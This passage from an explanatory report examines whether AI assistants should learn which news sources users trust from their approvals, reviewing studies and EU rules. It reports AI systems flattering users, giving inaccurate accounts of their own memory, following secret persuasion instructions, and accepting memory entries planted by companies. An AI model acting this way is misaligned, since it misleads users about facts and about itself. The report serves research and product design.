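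Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found only a weak preference for agreement in preference data, tested profiles on a larger scale. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented person and meant to elicit agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Using another person's profile had little effect, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the profile's content.

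All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so an average across models is a poor predictor for any one assistant. The profile's position also mattered. When a long technical conversation separated it from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level with no context. A developer should test the profile where the product puts it.

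These experiments also show that another user's chat history is a worse control than another user's profile, because a different person's conversations still made models agree inappropriately more often. The wording of the message had a larger effect than the profile did. With no profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. The test should therefore use exactly the same wording for Tom and Maria.

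Jain and colleagues found larger increases partly because they tested only personal conflicts, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested factual claims and other topics. For a question about heating bills, the Bhattacharjee study is probably the better guide, although its people were invented and its messages were designed to provoke agreement.

### Preferences that don't apply

An assistant can also apply a user's preference to an unrelated question. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. It compared six models without memory to the same models with four kinds of memory system. Overall scores were 26 to 61% lower with memory. This drop doesn't measure accuracy, because more than half of the questions tested whether answers became repetitive.

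The results for false statements are more relevant to Tom. Hu and colleagues wrote questions containing factual errors related to a user's profile and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it resisted them. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and 38–44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to 56–62. Both models are old, but the drops are too large to dismiss without testing current ones.

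Part of the problem was that the memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing in memory was relevant. The models' attention then gave more than twice as much weight to the memories as to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. So when Tom asks about vaccines, a system could retrieve a note that he trusts the installers' magazine. The test should include questions outside the topic where the system learned his trust, and the trust weights should not affect those answers.

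*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents *RPEval*, a test set in which models decide whether to ignore a stored preference, use it to support the answer or let it dominate. For example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm might ask for something to fall asleep to. When the right choice was to ignore the preference, people did so 86% of the time, while the four models did so only 6 to 38% of the time, even when reminded to consider whether the preference applied.

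Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The evidence is mixed, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst with a single preference. But when the models had to reject several irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 almost never rejected them all, while people did so 75% of the time. A better model therefore won't necessarily solve this problem.

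Feng and colleagues also count an answer as a "filter bubble" error if it covers only what the user prefers when general suggestions would also be appropriate. Their method has the model infer what the user probably wants from the wording of the request. If Tom had wanted only the magazine's view of heat pumps, he would probably have named the magazine, so a general question suggests that he wants a general answer. The method fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they collected from a commercial assistant. It could keep the magazine out of answers where Tom didn't want it, but it can't determine whether the magazine is right.

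### Testing trust learned from approvals

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had a system learn source trust from a person's approvals and then measured how this changed the answers that person received. The studies of agreement used invented people or mostly older models. GPT 5.1's good result in Jain's study is encouraging, but it concerned personal advice. A model could resist flattery and still cite whichever publisher the user likes, as the newer models in Hagar's experiment did.

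A direct test could begin with volunteers who rate answers in ordinary use for several months. The developer would learn each person's source weights from those ratings, freeze the weights, and run the comparison on new questions. The comparison should include a fourth version for each person, with weights learned after randomly shuffling that person's approvals among the answers they rated. Shuffling keeps the number of approvals the same but breaks their connection to the sources. If Tom's real weights change his answers no more than the shuffled ones do, the system has probably learned nothing useful about whom he trusts.

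The developer could also ask Tom which publishers he trusts on heating, without showing him the weights. Comparing his list with the weights would show whether the system had learned which publishers he himself trusts, which the developer can't tell from accuracy scores alone.

Hagar's software, TRACE, could run much of this test, because it lets researchers change a memory while keeping the model, instructions and search results fixed. But a controlled copy of an assistant may behave differently from the product, as Einarsson and colleagues found with their Icelandic service. In public use, the news outlets cited in its web answers leaned right overall and never included RÚV, the state broadcaster. When the researchers repeated the questions with the same model and nearly the same instructions, the political balance was neutral and RÚV appeared regularly. The two runs were a few days apart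 and collected citations differently, and the researchers couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

The last stage should therefore use people's real accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes such an audit. Just before the US midterms, 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between each user's two answers with memory off shows how much ChatGPT's answers vary without it.

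Tameez (2026) reports in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a Nieman Lab summary of an audit, that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. Answers with memory still differed significantly in structure from those without it, including in how they cited government websites. The audit tested everything ChatGPT remembered about each person, so it can't show whether trust in sources caused the differences. To test that, a developer would have to switch off the source weights and leave the rest of the memory on.

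## Finding out whether users end up better informed

A source weight can change an assistant's answer without changing what the user believes. Tom might skim the answer, discount it, or have already made up his mind from his neighbours' bills. To find out what difference the weights make, researchers have to measure what users read, believe and choose, and compare the results with those of users whose assistant worked differently.

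Nobody appears to have tested yet whether users end up better informed when an assistant learns from their approvals how much weight to give each source. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on ordinary AI answers and on attempts to change people's minds with chatbots.

### More topics from one newspaper

In autumn 2024, before launching its AI search feature publicly, The Washington Post tested it on people who searched its website. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed 37,561 of these readers over 38 days. Everyone searched the same archive and got the usual list of articles. About 29% of readers, chosen at random, also got an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles. The researchers describe the answers as based on the reader's query and the archive, and don't mention a profile of the reader.

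They sorted the archive into 58 topics, then counted the topics of the articles each reader opened and the answers that appeared on their screen. They called the 14 topics that reached the most people "shared information", and readers with AI answers took in 69% more of it. These readers also saw a wider range of topics. The effective number of topics per reader, calculated with the same entropy formula as the effective number of publishers, rose from 4.58 to 5.55.

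This is good news for anyone worried that AI answers narrow what people see even without personalization, but the size of the gain depends on how much weight an answer is given.

| What the researchers counted, per reader | Without AI answers | With AI answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information, with an answer worth one article | 0.68 | 1.14 | +69% |
| Shared information, with an answer worth half an article | 0.68 | 0.92 | +35% |
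| Shared information, opened articles only | 0.68 | 0.69 | +1% |
| Words in opened articles and answers | 1,710 | 1,953 | +14% |
| Effective number of topics, articles and answers | 4.58 | 5.55 | +21% |
| Effective number of topics, opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 | No significant change |

The answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information, although they added only 126 words per reader. When Lee and colleagues reran their topic software and got a different grouping of the archive, the effective number of topics rose only from 5.74 to 6.06. The increase is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller than in the main figures.

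Readers probably did look at the answers, since they spent about 13 seconds longer on each search. But the experiment recorded what appeared on the screen and did not test what anyone learned from it. It also can't show whether AI answers lead people to a wider range of publishers, because every article came from The Washington Post. A reader could go from four topics to six and still get only that newspaper's view of each. Similarly, an assistant could show Tom more about insulation, radiators and solar panels, all from the installers' magazine.

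The result still matters for source weights because the extra breadth came from material that readers had not clicked on. Among readers who opened articles, the effective number of topics was 3.81 for the articles alone and 5.48 with the answers included. The software selected that extra material, and personal weights would change it more easily than any other part of a person's reading.

An answer can also change the tone of its sources. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, checked 41,331 summaries that three web browsers made of articles from 15 American news outlets. On average, the article supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Most of the other errors came from loose wording or added background. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56% got a calmer summary, and about three in ten ideologically slanted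 articles got a more neutral one.

Less anger may be good for readers, since hostile posts seem to be what makes social media feeds polarizing. But slanted language helps a reader judge a publisher. If an assistant always rewrote Tom's favourite magazine in calm, neutral prose, he might never notice that it campaigns against heat pump subsidies. Xia and colleagues studied the summaries and not their readers, so any effect on readers is still a guess.

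### When the system takes the user's side

An older experiment found that people search differently when they use a chatbot. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a contested policy, such as forgiving student debt, and write a short essay about it. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same 47 documents, split about evenly between the two sides.

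The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 with the chatbot. People typed longer and more opinionated messages to the chatbot, and adding links to its sources made no difference. Still, the balanced chatbot didn't measurably change attitudes to the policy, and its users' essays were no more one-sided than search engine users' essays.

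A second experiment is closer to what learned source trust might do. Sharma and colleagues built a version of the chatbot that retrieved only neutral documents and documents supporting the user's view, and they instructed it to take the user's side. The difference between favourable and unfavourable queries was 43 points with this version, compared with 16 with the balanced chatbot. The essays also became more one-sided. Attitudes moved 0.27 points further in the direction people already leaned, on a six-point scale, but this result was only borderline statistically significant.

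The experiment changed both the documents and the instructions, so it can't isolate the effect of filtering sources. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomized one because the users of the balanced chatbot came from the first experiment. GPT-4 is now very old, but there is no obvious reason a better model would stop people from asking one-sided questions.

People also didn't rate the congenial chatbot as significantly more biased in their favour than the balanced one, although they did notice when a third version argued against them. A developer therefore shouldn't count on complaints to reveal that an assistant gives too much weight to the sources a user prefers. Tom would be more likely to complain if the assistant gave too much weight to the agency than if it gave too much to his magazine.

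The thumbs-ups in this study show another way for a feedback loop to start. Chatbot users gave more thumbs-ups to answers on their own side than to answers on the other side (an average of 0.29 compared with 0.21), but they also gave them more thumbs-downs (0.08 compared with 0.04). Both differences may reflect how many congenial answers users asked for and saw, rather than a preference for agreement. A system that added up thumbs-ups by publisher would record the slant of Tom's questions as trust in whichever publishers happened to answer them.

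### Outlets the user is expected to trust

Knowing whom Tom trusts could also help an assistant correct him. If he dismisses everything the energy agency publishes, he might accept the same finding from the installers' magazine. The closest test of this idea is *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election.

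Participants rated how much they believed a political claim, read three short responses to it, and then rated it again. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the other group, one came from a bot. A statistical model had predicted each person's preferred news outlets and style of argument from traits such as age, party and personality. The bot searched for relevant articles from ten outlets across the political spectrum, taking the predicted preferences into account, and wrote up to four sentences. For the false claim that inflation affects only Americans under 50, one version of the bot's response cited CNN and another cited The Economist.

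The researchers told the bot whether each claim was true, so it did not have to work this out. On a five-point scale, people who saw the bot moved an average of 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. (One table in the paper swaps the two groups' labels, but the text and the more detailed results agree that the bot group moved further.) The difference of 0.25 is about half a standard deviation, which is large for a message that takes less than a minute to read.

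The gain could have come from the correct answer, the well-written argument, the style or the outlets. The experiment can't separate these because no group got a bot that had the correct answer but ignored people's preferences. It therefore doesn't show that people accept the truth more readily from outlets they like. The bot also relied on guesses about which outlets people trusted, not on anything they had approved.

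One result suggests that matching a single outlet to the reader may not be the best method. People moved further towards the truth when the bot's response cited outlets with different political leanings than when all its outlets leaned the same way. Proma and colleagues did not randomly assign the mix of outlets, so the mixed responses may have been about claims that were easier to settle. But the result makes sense, because agreement between sources is stronger evidence if they could easily have disagreed.

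Some of the bot's arguments were poor. One participant saw the false claim that US population trends had never recovered from COVID. The bot replied that, according to AP News, the pandemic was receding, which shows very little about population. The bot reached the right conclusion because the researchers had given it the answer. Tom's assistant wouldn't have that help, and if it got heat pumps wrong, citing his favourite magazine could make the mistake more convincing.

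The same danger exists when the trusted messenger is the AI itself. *Just the Facts* (2026) combined three experiments in which a chatbot discussed conspiracy theories with a total of 2,594 people who believed them. For each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, the conversation reduced belief by about two more points out of 100. Trust wasn't randomly assigned, so something that goes with it, such as education, might explain part of this. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots can also persuade people of conspiracy theories, so trusting a chatbot is useful only when what it says is right.

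### Why an unexpected messenger can be more convincing

A trusted source can be especially persuasive when it reports something people didn't expect from it. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a heat pump would save him money. He believes the energy agency likes heat pumps and would report a saving 90% of the time if there were one and 45% of the time if there weren't. If the agency reports a saving, his odds double to 2 to 4, which is a 33% chance.

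He believes the magazine is sceptical and would report a saving 60% of the time if there were one, but only 5% of the time if there weren't. The same report from the magazine multiplies his odds by 12, to 3 to 1, so he becomes 75% confident. Similarly, a vaccine-hesitant reader could learn more from an endorsement by an outlet that usually criticizes health officials than from another official leaflet.

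A weight of 0.8 on the magazine makes poor use of this, because it mostly gives Tom more of the warnings he would expect. The assistant would do better to work out its answer from all the evidence first, and use Tom's trust only to decide which supporting report to explain most fully. If the magazine had once tested a heat pump in a stone house and found a saving, that test would be the best place to start. The assistant would still have to represent the magazine fairly and include any warnings that came with the test.

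Using trust this way changes the explanation but not the estimate. It works just as well with a list Tom wrote himself, so it gives a developer little reason to learn from approvals which sources he trusts.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Proma's participants were asked to pay attention to each claim and rated it again right after reading the responses. Effects in daily life can be much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own AI assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version that followed secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation.

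After eight weeks, this had moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants used the normal assistant for the same period and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the payment had been on a ballot, the quiet version would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

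The quiet version mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it do so, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and added economic news to the home page to create more. When it did mention the subject, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The rarity of these mentions doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings got more than twice as many mentions as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

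These results suggest that effects measured in short experiments, whether harmful or beneficial, may not hold in daily life. A bot that corrects people well in a five-minute study might correct very little over a year.

But unlike a quiet arguer, who has to wait for an opening, source weights act each time the user asks about the topic. If Tom asks 50 questions about heating this year, his weights can affect all 50 answers, and each answer will tell him something he wants to know. In this respect, his position is closer to the open conversation.

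He would also be less likely to notice. Velez and colleagues found that people with the quiet version rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That assistant argued against its users' views, whereas learned weights would usually favour sources that users agree with, and Sharma's participants didn't notice a bias in their favour. The risk of losing users might therefore discourage a company from covert persuasion, but may not discourage it from using source weights that match users' views.

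On the other hand, weights that favor Tom's existing view can't change his belief as much. If he is already 80% sure that a heat pump would raise his bill, they can raise his confidence by at most 20 points. The harm would more often be that he fails to learn he is wrong. An experiment that looked only for changes in belief would miss this, because his belief would stay the same.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that drawing on biased sources could have larger effects than the instructions they tested. Their figure of 0.034 is therefore a good estimate of the effect of an assistant that slips brief arguments into unrelated chats, but a poor guide to how source weights would affect someone who has asked for the facts.

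### Advice that leans towards the user

An assistant can side with the user and still leave them better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after chatting for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

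The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, from about one without a chatbot. In a separate survey, 82% of 249 researchers expected such a chatbot to widen the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

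The gain in people's accuracy, though modest, is better evidence of learning than the convergence in their choices, because they could all be converging on a mistake. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot despite its slant.

The more sycophantic version raised the share of considerations supporting the user by 15 percentage points, to 77%, which was enough to eliminate the convergence. People lost that benefit, but they didn't end up further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Source weights could have a similar effect if they removed one or two opposing reports from each answer, although these tasks involved no web search or publishers.

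Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people allow for flattery when they expect it. Someone who knows that a chatbot tends to agree can discount its agreement and still use the facts it gives. Their evidence is that choices converged less among people who seldom used AI and may have been less aware of the problem.

Tom can't make this kind of correction for source weights he doesn't know about. He may discount the assistant's friendly tone but still accept its figure.

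Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were slightly less keen to use it again. This suggests that people don't reward ever more agreement, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants assistants to learn from approvals. Cheng's participants preferred a chatbot that affirmed them, but the alternative in that study was criticism, whereas here it was a chatbot that already agreed a good deal.

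### What the evidence supports so far

The case for AI answers in general is fairly good. AI answers showed newspaper readers more topics than they would have clicked on, and ordinary AI advice made people somewhat more accurate even though it flattered them. Neither result depended on information about which publishers a person trusted.

The case for adding source trust is much weaker. Proma's bot did well, but perhaps only because it had the right answers. Sharma's congenial chatbot was the only system here to select documents that suited the user's view, and it made people's questions and essays more one-sided. That experiment was small and old, and the system was more slanted than most learned weights would be. A developer who had to decide today should therefore leave learned weights out of factual answers. The evidence of harm is thin, but there is even less evidence of benefit, and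 answers without the weights already work reasonably well.

This judgment could change if the weights came from people whose approvals track accuracy. None of these experiments separated such people from the rest.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle this question would need three groups using the same assistant for several months. The first group would get no source weights, the second would get weights based on a list of publishers each person wrote, and the third would get weights learned from each person's approvals.

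*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest to this design. In the study, 992 people were asked to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a model with no personalization. Others used a model that drew on their earlier conversations, which resembles learned information about a user, or one that drew on an initial survey, which resembles declared information. People with personalized models differed in how they sought advice and shared information. But the study was about personal advice, and five days is too short for source weights to build up.

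In the longer experiment, everyone should start by writing a list of trusted publishers, even the people whose lists the assistant will ignore. Otherwise, writing the list might make one group think harder about sources than the others. Everyone should then use an unweighted assistant for two months and rate its answers, so that the system has approvals to learn from. The researchers would randomly assign people to groups only after those two months.

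The main outcome should be how accurate people's beliefs are, taking their confidence into account. Researchers can ask for a probability, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. If Tom is 80% sure that his bill will rise, he scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Weights that made people more confident without making them right more often would worsen their average score.

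Bills take a year to arrive, so the researchers would also need questions that resolve sooner, such as next month's inflation rate or the result of a product test due for publication. They should include some questions that people's favourite publishers get wrong. They should also record how many publishers each person reads, whether people know the weights exist, and whether they keep using the assistant.

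An average could hide the most important result, because learned weights might help careful raters like Maria as much as they hurt people like Tom. The researchers can tell the two kinds of rater apart by including some welcome but false reports in the first two months and recording who approves of them. They could then measure the effect of learned weights on each kind separately.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the same error rates as in the earlier calculations, each group needs about

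n = 2 × 7.85 / d².

Detecting an effect of 0.12, the gain in accuracy from ordinary AI advice, would take about 1,090 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034, the result of eight weeks of quiet argument, would take about 13,600 per group. Testing people's knowledge at the start would reduce both numbers, because the researchers could adjust for existing differences.

Participants also have to ask about the subjects in the test. If only 60% do, the average effect shrinks to 60% of its size and the experiment needs 2.8 times as many people. Velez's team had this problem even though they chose a topic to avoid it. A better approach would be to recruit people who will soon have to research a decision anyway, such as buying a heat pump or a used car.

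If declared weights made people more accurate and learned weights did not, the developer should let users list the sources they trust instead of learning weights from their approvals. If learned weights helped only the careful raters, the assistant could switch them on for people who had passed a similar test. If the group with learned weights rated its answers higher but was no better informed, the higher ratings would not justify using the weights for questions of fact.

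## Giving users control over the list of trusted sources

Even if an experiment showed that learned weights helped careful raters like Maria, she could correct a bad weight only if she knew it existed. Studies of current memory features suggest that many users don't know what an assistant has stored about them, and that deleting this information can be harder than it looks.

### What users know about their stored memories

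For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 Americans ask their own chatbot accounts the same 13 questions in spring 2025, half on ChatGPT and half on Gemini. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 68% had not known that ChatGPT kept a collection of memories. Even among the 238 who had memories stored, 55% were unaware of the feature. Gemini used search history to personalize its answers at the time, and 67% of its users didn't know that.

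After looking at their memories, 23% of the ChatGPT users wanted to edit them for privacy reasons, and another 36% said they might. If those who already knew about the feature wanted edits equally often, only about one in ten users with stored memories (45% × 23%) would know about them and definitely want to edit them. A settings page for source weights would probably get little use too.

At that stage, 91% still intended to use memory in future. At the end of the study, after seeing their personalized answers, only 26% chose to keep personalization on. That drop probably overstates how many people would turn personalization off in ordinary use, because the study drew attention to it and included questions about loans and housing, where people may find it unfair. Awareness may also have grown since 2025. But the drop suggests that agreeing to a feature in the abstract is weak evidence that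 someone would endorse it after seeing what it does.

Users also seldom choose what an assistant remembers. Dash and colleagues found that only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memories followed a request such as "remember" or "note that". The system created the other 96% without such a request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same result, with direct commands accounting for 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. Early in 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page that they were "in control" of what ChatGPT remembers. Users could delete memories afterwards, but they had not asked for most of them.

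Most of the memories (84%) followed directly from what the user had written. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, which includes ordinary details such as names, although CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) calls these data sensitive. Only 7% contained the especially sensitive kinds, most often health information, but 54% of the participants had at least one such memory. OpenAI's documentation nevertheless said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. A list of trusted sources could have the same problem, because one or two entries about politics might reveal a user's views.

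### Deleting what the system has learned

Miranda Bogen leads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, where her team tested whether chatbots forget what users tell them to forget. Bogen reports in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that the memory sometimes disappeared. At other times the assistant confirmed the deletion, but further questions showed that it still had the information. One reader of the essay tried to reproduce this failure with ChatGPT and couldn't, and the test dates from 2025, before OpenAI rebuilt its memory system. The test therefore shows that deletion can fail, but not how often it fails now.

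An assistant's statement that it has or lacks information about a user is poor evidence. In the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, when people had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, ChatGPT still replied 39% of the time that it didn't know their name. A developer should check a deletion by inspecting the stored data and comparing answers from before and after, not by asking the assistant.

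Bogen also points out that memories and conversations are stored separately, so a user may have to delete both. A system that learns source weights adds a third record, the user's approvals. Suppose the system has 50 ratings of answers based on the magazine, 42 of them approvals, and Tom deletes the magazine's weight. If the system keeps the ratings, its next update will restore the weight to 43/52, or 0.83.

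The system could prevent this by deleting the ratings too, but new approvals would gradually rebuild the weight. It would be safer to treat the deletion as an instruction not to learn about the magazine again unless Tom changes his mind. But the system would then have to remember that Tom removed the magazine, a fact he may have wanted it to forget.

### Entries that other people write

Companies have an incentive to get themselves onto users' lists of trusted sources. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had tried to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or authoritative sources without users noticing. Its researchers found 50 different attempts over 60 days. The companies were all legitimate businesses, from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One attempt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

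Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It found that the effect of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and that several problems users had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. But even a low success rate could matter, because one stored entry can influence many later answers, and Hagar's experiment showed that a short note about a favourite publisher changes what current assistants cite.

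If an assistant accepts entries to Tom's list of trusted sources without his confirmation, an entry is weak evidence that he trusts the source. A heat pump manufacturer could be on the list because Tom admires its tests, or because its marketing department managed to add it. The system should record where each entry came from and not use the entry until Tom confirms it on a screen that outside content can't fill in.

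A planted entry is even harder to remove from a system that learns. Suppose the manufacturer gets onto Tom's list in March, and the assistant cites it in 20 answers before he finds the entry in June. He may have approved 15 of those answers because they were short and friendly. If the developer deletes only the entry, the manufacturer keeps a 75% approval rate that it would not have earned without the entry. The developer therefore also has to discard the approvals that followed the entry.

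Confirmation doesn't solve the whole problem, since companies can openly ask users for it. Publishers already ask readers to add them to Google's Preferred Sources, and Tom would sometimes click such a button more because of good marketing than considered trust. But he would at least know he had made the choice.

Microsoft advises users to review what their assistant remembers and delete anything they don't recognize. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. Tom can check the references, but the explanation is less reliable, given how often ChatGPT was wrong about whether it knew a user's name.

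### Design choices and their costs

Asking Tom before saving a source protects him from both planted entries and mistaken inferences, but it also interrupts him. ChatGPT saved about one memory for every 11 messages in the conversations where Dash and colleagues found memories, and few people would tolerate a question each time. Entries about sources would be rarer, and the system could wait until it had plenty of ratings and Tom was already asking about heating before it asked, "Should I rely more on the installers' magazine when you ask about running costs?" If Tom ignored the question, the system should save nothing. Some useful preferences would never reach the list, and some people would agree just to make the question go away.

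Dash and colleagues built a tool that warns users when a message could lead an assistant to store a sensitive memory, and suggests another wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages avoided linking the sensitive information to the user. A developer could similarly put a notice beside the thumbs-up button telling Tom that his rating will affect which publishers the assistant relies on. He might then rate fewer answers, or use his ratings to promote publishers he likes.

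Showing Tom the list is easy if the system stores a readable entry for each source. It is much harder if the trust exists only as a tendency in a reward model. That is a good reason to store source trust separately, even if a less readable model predicts Tom's approvals better. Readable lists can also disappear as products change. Android Authority reports that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's clean list of memories, so users often have to delete whole chats that they suspect of causing odd answers.

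Showing how the weights affect each answer costs more, because the assistant has to produce a second answer without them, which could nearly double the computing cost. To save money, the developer could run the comparison only on factual questions and show a note only when the weights change the estimate or recommendation. The note would give Tom the information he needs to decide whether he endorses the weighting.

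Limiting trust to one subject would stop the magazine from influencing answers about vaccines, but it would leave less evidence for each weight. If Tom has rated 50 answers across ten subjects, each subject averages five ratings, too few to learn much from. Subjects are also hard to separate, since a question about heat pump subsidies concerns both heating and politics. When the assistant is unsure how to classify a question, it should ignore the weight. The limit should also cover the type of page, because Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may extend that trust to comments that anyone can post there.

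Entries could expire, since a publisher can change its owner or its testing methods. If they expired gradually, though, Tom's estimate could change from a loss to a saving without any new evidence about heat pumps. Suppose the magazine's weight starts at 0.8 and moves halfway to the neutral value of 0.5 each year. His estimate would be a loss of 100 euros at first, a loss of 25 after one year and a saving of about 12 after two.

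A fixed expiry date with a reminder is clearer, although Tom then has to answer another question. New approvals should not renew the entry automatically, because the feedback loop between weights and approvals could then keep it from ever expiring.

A button that regenerates the answer without Tom's profile would let him check whether the profile had changed it. But he would have to think of pressing it, and he has least reason to do so when the first answer matches his views. The second answer wouldn't be neutral, because models are biased toward some sources even without a profile. For a fair comparison, the assistant would also have to search again from his original question and ignore his earlier messages.

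For factual questions, the developer could also guarantee a minimum of independent evidence, for example with the floor on weights described earlier. A floor of 0.3 reduces the error in Tom's estimate from 400 euros to 350 if the agency is right, but increases it from 100 euros to 150 if the magazine is right. A better rule would require the assistant to read at least one competent report from outside Tom's list and describe it fairly, because this doesn't depend on choosing the right floor.

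The rule still takes some control away from Tom, because the company has to decide which publishers are competent and independent. A weak report may also get space it doesn't deserve when nothing better exists, and the assistant should then tell Tom that it found no good independent evidence. He should be able to see the rule, and probably to turn it off, but a thumbs-up should not turn it off by default.

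Some of these measures depend more on Tom's attention than others. In *Personalization Double Binds*, a later version of their paper, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues conclude that common controls such as memory lists and explicit instructions are insufficient, partly because so few people knew about the lists. That makes the defaults especially important, because saving nothing without confirmation and always including independent evidence would protect people who never open the settings. The list, the expiry dates and the button would mainly help people who already suspect a problem.

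### When a list of outlets reveals political opinions

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveal certain sensitive facts, including a person's political opinions, religious beliefs and health. For an assistant that learns from its users, the most relevant exception is explicit consent.

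Data can fall under Article 9 without directly stating a sensitive fact. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation and so be covered. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the article's prohibition applies even if the information revealed is incorrect and the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that the system was only learning about sources.

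By this reasoning, a note that Tom trusts the installers' magazine on heating is probably not sensitive, but a note that he trusts Fox News and distrusts MSNBC on elections probably is, because most people could guess his politics from it. Many lists fall in between. Trust in one mainstream newspaper may reveal little, but weights for ten news outlets could reveal a lot, and a system that keeps learning could end up recording something sensitive without anyone deciding that it should.

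The developer could exclude news outlets and political subjects from learning. This would be simpler than monitoring each list for signs of political opinion, which would mean estimating every user's politics. Users who want the assistant to favour certain outlets could list them and give explicit consent to storing the list. A thumbs-up on an answer about immigration isn't explicit consent, since the user may not know that it creates a record of which sources they trust on politics.

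The GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which is how the participants in Dash's study obtained their memories. Tom could use the same right to ask for his source weights, even if the assistant had no page showing them. However, if the file listed the magazine's weight as 0.8, he still wouldn't know how that number affects his answers.

### Which assistants must offer an option without profiling

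Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". If a designated service uses a recommender system, Article 38 requires it to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, for example by predicting their preferences. Learning how much a user trusts each source fits that definition closely. Following a list that a user wrote may not, because the assistant doesn't have to predict anything about them.

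The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 the duty does not yet bind ChatGPT.

| Service | Status in early December 2026 | Option without profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and Bing, with their AI summaries | Very large search engines | Required for search, though its application to the text of a summary is less clear |
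| ChatGPT, when it searches the web | Very large search engine since August 2026 | Required from January 2027 |
| ChatGPT, when it answers without searching | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Gemini, Claude and Copilot as separate apps | Apparently not designated | Not required under Article 38 |

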